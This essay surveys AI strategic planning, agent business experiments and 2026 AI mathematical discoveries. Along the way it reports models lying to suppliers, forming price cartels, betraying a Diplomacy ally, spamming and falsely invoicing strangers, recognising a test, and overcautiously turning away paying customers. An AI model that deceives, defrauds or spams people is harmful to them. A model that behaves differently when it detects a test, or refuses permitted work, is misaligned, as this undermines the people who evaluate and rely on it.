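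Abstraction divides a plan into stages. Someone who plans a trip as "get to the airport, fly, get to the hotel" can choose a flight without considering every turn in the destination city. This reduction in search depends on the stages being nearly independent. If each stage could leave the next in any of ten starting positions, the planner would have to search the later stages once for each position, and the total would rise to 3.1 million, which is still tiny. If every early choice affected every later one, dividing the plan into stages wouldn't reduce the search at all.

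Carrying out a long plan also takes reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its chance rises to about 90%. In most real work, many mistakes can be fixed, so the ability to notice them can matter more than a slightly lower error rate.

### AlphaGo and move 37

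Go has far too many positions for any program to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo dealt with this by combining search with two neural networks. The rules of Go gave the program a perfect world model. A policy network, trained on human experts' games, picked out plausible moves. A value network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

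Before each move, AlphaGo repeated a cycle many thousands of times:

1. It followed the tree of moves it had already examined, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of the expression below.
2. When it reached a new position, it estimated the chance of winning with the value network and by playing a quick game to the end.
3. It used the result to update the average for every move along the path.

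$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average result of a move so far, *P* is the policy network's initial estimate of how plausible the move is, and *c* is a constant. *N(s)* counts the visits to the position, and *N(s,a)* counts how often the search has tried the move. The second term favours moves that look plausible but have rarely been tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the average result eventually outweighs the initial estimate. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

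In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. For its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played at that stage. AlphaGo estimated that a human expert would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, but its search selected it anyway. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, by four games to one.

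Move 37 is good evidence that a machine can find a strong strategic move that it would have avoided if it had only imitated its human examples. But Go made this unusually easy, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the program can play millions of practice games, each with a definite winner.

Even in Go, skill of this kind can have weaknesses that an opponent can find. Lee won the fourth game after a surprising move of his own. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a later, superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, although it didn't play Go well in general. Average results against ordinary opponents can therefore overstate how well a strategy will hold up against someone determined to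 defeat it.

### Cicero and negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies to make much progress, but no rule forces them to keep their promises.

AlphaGo's method of training by playing against itself is not enough for a game in which seven players can form alliances. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this method can lead a program to a policy that holds up against any opponent. With seven players there is no such guarantee, and a program that has practised only with copies of itself may rely on cooperation that people would never offer.

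Meta's Cicero, which its developers described in *Science* in 2022, therefore used a model of how people play. It used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player was likely to do. A planning algorithm then looked for moves that did well against those predictions without straying too far from human play. A language model wrote messages consistent with the chosen moves, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would have harmed Cicero's position.

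Cicero played 40 online games with 82 people who didn't know it was a machine. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It is less clear how much of this success came from negotiating. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games and concluded that Cicero usually outplayed people on the board but had limited skill at persuasion and deception.

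AlphaGo and Cicero each played only one game. A general-purpose system has to plan without an algorithm that engineers built around the rules.

### Whether language models can plan

For several years Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models could not plan. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes puzzles in which a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the group replaced words such as "pick up" with unrelated ones but kept the same logic, it solved fewer than one in 20. The new names would not have affected a real planner, so the drop was strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording.

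Kambhampati proposed generate-and-test instead, in which a language model suggests plans and a separate program checks them. In 2024 his group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. It solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of longer ordinary puzzles that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved them all in a fraction of a second.

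*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered the scores of all the language models, but by less than in earlier studies.

Language models can therefore now plan in the puzzles that were first used to argue that they couldn't. Their weakness with disguised names was real and persisted into 2025. However, none of these puzzles tests strategy, because the model is given all the facts, the legal actions and the goal, and it faces no opponent.

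Matches between models also test how they handle an opponent. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0, but some earlier games ended because a model couldn't produce a legal move. The same year, the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy, and o3 again did best. It persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed Claude. These results rank models against one another but don't compare them with people, and the models are now several generations old.

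### A simulated vending machine

Running a business takes longer than playing a board game and has no list of legal moves. The AI testing company Andon Labs built a simple simulation in which a model operates a vending machine. In the first results, from early 2025, the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*). The failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a lack of memory did not seem to explain them.

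Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, choose stock and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. According to the prompt, the only measure of success is the bank balance at the end of the year.

GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model that was 99% reliable on each message would almost never finish if a single mistake ruined the business. Models have clearly become much better at staying on course and recovering from errors.

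They still seem well short of good human play. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. Andon Labs did not get this figure by having people run the machine.

The balance also excludes the cost of running the model. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a year's run cost $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol ended with $14,428 and Astra with $1,087 more, but subtracting the model costs reduces Astra's lead to $381.

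In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can undercut one another, trade or cooperate. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. All three earned less than they had alone:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
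| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

The models' private reasoning shows their strategies more clearly than their balances do. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, but it lied to suppliers. In one run, its supplier refused to give it a discount, so it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted price. The second supplier matched that price.

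Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, the models were exploiting another party's ignorance to get a better deal. This behaviour is strategic but undesirable. It may also be less useful outside the simulation, where a wholesaler can check claims with a competitor or stop doing business with a liar.

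Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, came only 12th, even though it is one of the strongest models on general benchmarks. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, summarises Andon Labs' explanation. Fable recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it, including how the simulation sets demand. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Knowing about the test did not make Fable good at it, but it does make the score a doubtful guide to how Fable would behave if it believed the business was real.

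### Real businesses

Andon Labs has also put models in charge of real businesses, beginning with a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this as a logical next step from the simulation. In April 2026, an agent based on Google's Gemini took over a café in Stockholm, where people made and served the coffee. It arranged electricity, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the agent had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up, and taken $5,700 in sales. A member of Andon Labs' staff attributed the strange orders to the agent's context window, because the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of it.

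In other tests, agents had more freedom and did worse. The company Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 hours to promote an existing phone app. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the model made some sound improvements to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned no revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it switched to invoicing strangers for work it had never done. Most of the agents were inactive for much of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

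#### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the most recent and most careful of these tests. It covered 15 businesses, five for each of three models, and the agents had to come up with the business ideas themselves. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The rules prohibited unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

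| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18–254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95–503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130–311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent the least. It bought little advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs described it as "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". On these results that was correct, since an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all 15. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) relays the company's view that Astra reached that conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

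Of the $698 that Fable's five businesses took in, $654 came from permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. Both meet an urgent need, which suits a 24-hour delivery rule. Fable was weak at turning visitors into customers. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The five businesses spent about $1,711 in total. At the 4% rate they would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly broken even, assuming the same average sale and no cost to fill the extra orders.

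The test was short, produced only eleven sales and took place in the unusual weeks before Christmas, so it can't support a firm conclusion about how good the models are at business. It also had no comparison group of people given $1,000 and 77 hours under the same rules, and many human founders would surely have lost money too. The results do show that these models could not reliably find a profitable opening in three days, but that the agents could set up working businesses and sell to strangers, which none of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had managed in September.

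### Judging business plans

Researchers can test many more strategies by asking experts to rate plans than by carrying the plans out. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

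To study how well AI evaluates strategies, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, compared language models' rankings of business models with those of human experts. An AI had written 60 of the business models, and another 60 came from a competition. Individual AI judgements were often inconsistent and biased. When the researchers combined many judgements from different language models and prompts, the rankings resembled the experts'.

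Both studies measure agreement with experts or approval from them, and experts are often wrong about which businesses will succeed. A well-written plan can also earn a high rating without a good strategy, and language models are best at writing fluently. Gemini 4 Neon's five ideas may have looked sensible on paper. The ratings are evidence that a model can produce a plan worth considering, but they can't replace market results.

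### Forecasting contests

Forecasts can be checked much more reliably, because the event either happens or doesn't. The questions also concern the future, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a leading model inside a harness that guides it through a long research process.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, with new topical questions each week. People and bots compete on the same questions, but bots can't win prizes. A bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, while one from the start-up Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 August, late in the summer Cup, which had a bot first and people second and third. (De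 Neufville works with Preseen.) When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team made up of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals:

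| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a gap of 0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

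A second, more controversial comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported in July 2026 that leading AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) pointed out that none of the 527 forecasters tested reliably beat this price, and 442 scored worse than someone who simply copied it would have. On those questions, parity could mean only that both the AI and the superforecasters stay close to the market, so the Metaculus results are the better evidence.

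A strategy requires more than a good forecast. In a forecasting contest, the questions are given, and a forecaster's answer normally has no effect on the outcome. The baker has to think of selling cakes in the first place, and then predict how the rival would respond to each choice, bread or cakes. The baker will only ever observe the response to the one they choose.

Trading comes closer to turning forecasts directly into a strategy, because a trader profits whenever a forecast is sufficiently better than the price. One start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, and Alexander believes him. But many people are trying this, and those with the best results are the most likely to talk about them, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

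### Who chooses the goal

Strategy includes choosing goals, and the tests differ in how much of that they leave to the system:

| Test | What the tester supplies | What the system chooses | Who responds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | All the facts, legal actions and goal | The order of the actions | Nobody |
| Chess and Go | The rules and what counts as winning | Moves | One opponent |
| Diplomacy | The rules and what counts as winning | Moves, allies and messages | Six opponents |
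| Vending-Bench 2 | The business, its location and the aim | Suppliers, stock and prices | Simulated suppliers and customers |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Money, rules and the aim of profit | The business, product and advertising | Real customers |
| Forecasting contests | The question | A probability | Usually nobody |

Make Me a Million-Bench gives the system the most choice. The system chooses intermediate goals, such as selling to builders, but the tester sets the final aim, which is profit. None of these tests requires a system to decide what is worth pursuing when several aims conflict, as a government or a charity must.

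Success in closed games has only partly carried over to other tasks. AlphaGo's skill at Go did not transfer, but its combination of learned judgement and search influenced many later systems. Language models that plan well in puzzles and simulations have also handled much of the routine work of a real business, such as obtaining permits, building websites and taking payments.

Finding customers is the skill that has carried over least from simulation to the real tests. In Vending-Bench 2, customers come to the machine without the agent having to find them, in numbers that depend on the weather, the season and the price. An agent can do well by buying cheaply and keeping the machine stocked. In the real tests, GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of a day looking for customers, Qwen and Grok resorted to spam, and all 12 sales in Make Me a Million-Bench came through Google's advertisements. A higher score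 in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model could start a business.

The real tests have the opposite bias because they are short. A new business often has to spend money on its product and reputation before it earns any. An agent scored on its balance after 77 hours has little reason to do that, even if it might be a good strategy over a year.

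## New ideas: what counts as one and what AI has produced

One of Fable's businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench sold same-day funeral programmes. Whether that was a new idea depends on the definition. Here, a new idea must be novel, valuable and not simply copied. This excludes a random string of letters, which is novel but worthless, and a perfect proof of Pythagoras's theorem, which is valuable but old.

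The condition about copying is needed because a system can present something it found as its own work. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Paul Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. The search was useful but produced no new mathematics.

### New to whom, and new in what way

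In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A pupil who works out unaided that there is no largest prime has had an idea of only the first kind, because Euclid proved it more than 2,000 years ago.

Solving open problems is better evidence of a language model's originality than answering exam questions. A teacher can usually tell that an idea was new to a pupil, but this is very hard to tell with a model, because its training data may have contained the idea. It is easier to tell whether a result is new to history, because if nobody had proved a theorem before, there was no proof to copy.

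Boden also describes three ways to reach a new idea. A thinker can combine familiar ideas that nobody had put together. They can explore a space of possibilities whose rules are already fixed, as AlphaGo did when it found move 37. Or they can change the rules that define the space. Boden's example is August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring, when chemists had thought in terms of open chains.

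Whether a discovery explores a space or changes it depends on how one defines the space. Kekulé changed the space of chain molecules, but he only explored the larger space of ways atoms can join. A critic can nearly always find a larger space in which a discovery looks like exploration.

### Lovelace's objection and the test named after her

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

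Turing replied to two possible readings of Lovelace's claim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The first is that machines never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from what their teachers taught them. The second is that machines can't surprise us. He answered that they often surprised him, since people don't foresee everything that follows from the instructions they give a machine.

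Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a faulty program is surprising too. But Turing also suggested building a machine that learns, and predicted that its teacher would often know very little about what went on inside it. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made this kind of ignorance into a criterion in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes their test if it meets three conditions:

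1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output isn't a fluke or a hardware error, because the machine can repeat the process that produced it.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced the output from its design, stored knowledge and basic functions.

The test's main weakness is that it measures what the designer can explain rather than what the machine has created. Developers can't trace how a language model's billions of weights produce a limerick, so even a dull one might pass. If researchers later learned to explain every step a model took to find an important proof, the model would fail, although the proof would be just as new. No program that follows fixed rules could pass if its designer had unlimited time, because the designer could work through the rules by hand.

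### How evolutionary code search finds new results

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2023, produced an early result that no person or machine had found before. It worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points in a grid such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, with three possible values for each coordinate, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest collection known before FunSearch had 496.

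FunSearch searched for a program that would build a large collection of points, rather than for the collection itself. Its developers wrote a program that added points one at a time but left out the function that determines which point to try next. A language model wrote thousands of versions of that function, and FunSearch scored each by the size of the collection it produced. With one version, the program built a collection of 512 points.

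AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, can rewrite whole programs. It is a generate-and-test loop in which a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, the code that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve stores every program it tries in a database with its score. For each new prompt it picks some, favouring high scores but keeping some variety, and a language model proposes changes to them. Successful pieces of code therefore spread and combine, as useful genes do in evolution. The variety matters because a search that always started from the best program could get stuck refining an approach that can't get much better.

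AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. A program can apply the method repeatedly to larger matrices, and for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix the saving grows:

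$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^{5} \approx 0.90$$

This is about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method uses. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the algebra. People posed the problem and wrote the evaluator, but nobody at Google knew how to order a computer to use 48 multiplications, so Lovelace's objection fails here in its literal form. In Boden's terms, AlphaEvolve was exploring, because the evaluator fixed in advance what counted as a solution. It was also far from reliable. Its developers tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it improved on the best known answer in about a fifth of them.

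### Who did what in 2026

General-purpose models have since attempted problems that have no score to improve step by step, where it is hard to tell from a half-finished proof whether it will work.

| Result | Who posed the problem | Who supplied the method | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge and Claude | Lean and several other proof checkers |
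| Local smoothing | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | OpenAI's models | Lean |
| Faster 3SUM and shortest paths | Computer scientists | An Anthropic model, by a route two researchers had already tried | Two experts, who rewrote the proof |
| Progress on 372 problems | Mathematicians in many fields | An OpenAI model | Lean for some papers, readers for others |
| Elliptic curves of rank at least 32 | Number theorists | Noam Elkies, with AI-assisted searches | Direct calculation |
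| Protein binders | OpenAI's researchers | GPT-6.2, with specialised models | Laboratory tests |

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called a kernel checks every step, so readers don't have to check the steps themselves or take them on trust.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before, but a formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis limits how far the true count can differ from that estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

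Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and which extends to other complex numbers. Apart from the negative even numbers, every *s* that makes the function zero should have real part 1/2. These zeros should thus all lie on one line.

In August 2026 a research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, TechSpot reported. Anthropic gives the previous record as 41.6%. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem "was in need of a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one.

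In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros can't exceed some fixed limit below 1. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) gives the model's limit as 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

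Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That simpler problem involves counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated several times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there can be at most 100 solutions.

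Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Alpöge's proof gets the same effect from a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Number theorists have used such lifts for decades, but this proof needs a chain that gets longer as the range of primes grows. Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting, and that Claude then proposed a chain of about √*x* lifts to control the primes up to *x*. He says this suggestion is the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

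The written version by Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, makes it possible to see why the length matters. Liu estimates the size of one determinant from above and from below. The upper estimate gets smaller as the chain gets longer, and the two estimates are compatible only if

$$m\,\mathcal{R} \le \text{error terms}, \qquad m \approx \sqrt{x}$$

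Here *m* is the number of lifts, and $\mathcal{R}$ measures, up to scaling, how far a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value. If the error terms stayed the same, a chain ten times as long would allow only a tenth of the excess. With √*x* lifts, the scaled excess shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*x*. A zero to the right of the line would make the scaled excess larger than that for some *x*, so no such zero exists. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

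Alpöge is the only witness to which suggestions came from Claude. He works for the company that makes it, which is a reason for caution. But he had hoped to solve this problem himself since his student days, and few mathematicians would lightly give away credit for this theorem. McBurnett (2026) quotes him in *After the heroes* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The correctness of the proof doesn't depend on his account. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 modules compile and that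 the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On the same day, someone else announced a proof written entirely by people. According to *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that proof is still under review, and readers have reported several problems with it.

#### Whether a proof nobody has read contains an idea

De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. No one has read all 17 million lines. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

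This objection is to the proof's value, since nobody seriously disputes that the theorem is now known. It was fair for the first few days, but by the end of November Baiying Liu had produced a conventional text of about 700 pages, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 29 November, Liu and the company AxiomMath separately released proofs that use the same strategy to extend the result to a larger family of zeta functions. Since the strategy could be extended, the original proof very likely contains ideas.

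Some parts of the proof have been understood much faster than others. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard arithmetic bound, which comes from the theta lifts, and two well-understood steps that turn the bound into the theorem. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short version of the easier steps but does not derive the bound.

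Some AI proofs are readable. The mathematician Will Sawin told Gizmodo that an OpenAI model's disproof of another famous conjecture looks very similar to proofs mathematicians write, and that someone who hasn't read many might not notice a difference.

#### Two conjectures about the limits of computing

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A well-known method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier, which says that most experts believed no method could lower either exponent. Many people had tried and failed. Each problem also has some 15 to 20 equivalents, so a faster method for one problem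 would speed up its whole group.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both conjectures with a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method had no overheads. The result matters because researchers had used the conjectures to argue that dozens of other problems have no faster solution.

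Virginia Vassilevska Williams said afterwards that people had come close to finding the proof. She had long believed that a related set of conjectures was false, and had an approach for refuting them that needed a suitable algebraic construction. She tried one well-known family of constructions and her student Shyan Akmal tried a few more, but none worked. Claude's proof used the same approach with a construction from a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith.

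She later gave Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper with the conjectures to Anthropic's public models, and two simple prompts were enough to get the result. She concludes that her field could have managed without the internal model. But she already knew the answer when she chose those papers, and picking the right paper out of decades of literature was much of what had been missing.

Her account also contains evidence that the model wasn't simply copying, since it invented parts of the proof that it could have cited from existing work. The two experts replaced those parts, removed the proof's reliance on random choices and strengthened the theorem.

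Later that month Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a third belief of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that any method's exponent must grow in proportion to *n*. An internal Claude model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly, and the proof is in Lean. According to the page that hosts the paper, humans understand "some parts" of it.

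#### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them, a remarkable rate for open problems, though some were probably open only because few people had tried them.

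Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Three in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found within a day. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check.

Later in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day.

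#### Elliptic curves and proteins

People supplied much more of the method for finding the new elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Anyone with a computer can check that the listed solutions are independent. The curves are new, but Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the technique to Elkies's work in 2006.

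Protein designs can be checked with a laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 used reasoning and code to design proteins intended to attach to five chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and select candidates. OpenAI reported that 11% of the designs bound to targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). A random protein would almost never bind to a chosen target, so the designs clearly contain real information. However, binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and the 11% doesn't measure GPT-6.2's ability alone because the specialised models contributed too.

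### The objection that AI only recombines known ideas

Many critics accept all these results but deny that they are original, because they say the models only rearranged what was in their training text. If they mean that every ingredient already existed, the same is true of nearly every new idea. Every theorem in Lean's main library follows from three standard axioms and the rules of logic. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection is considered original, though it combined Thomas Malthus's account of populations outgrowing their food with what breeders knew about selection.

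Recombining is also much harder than it sounds. If mathematicians know 10,000 techniques, there are about 167 billion ways to choose three of them. Almost all of these combinations are useless, and most of the skill is in choosing the useful ones. Experts had known the ingredients of the quasi-Riemann proof for years without combining them.

A more interesting version of the objection is that a model can combine existing methods but can't produce a new one. A model's proof would refute this version if specialists found in it a method that came from neither the literature nor a human collaborator. The evidence would be stronger if they then used the method elsewhere.

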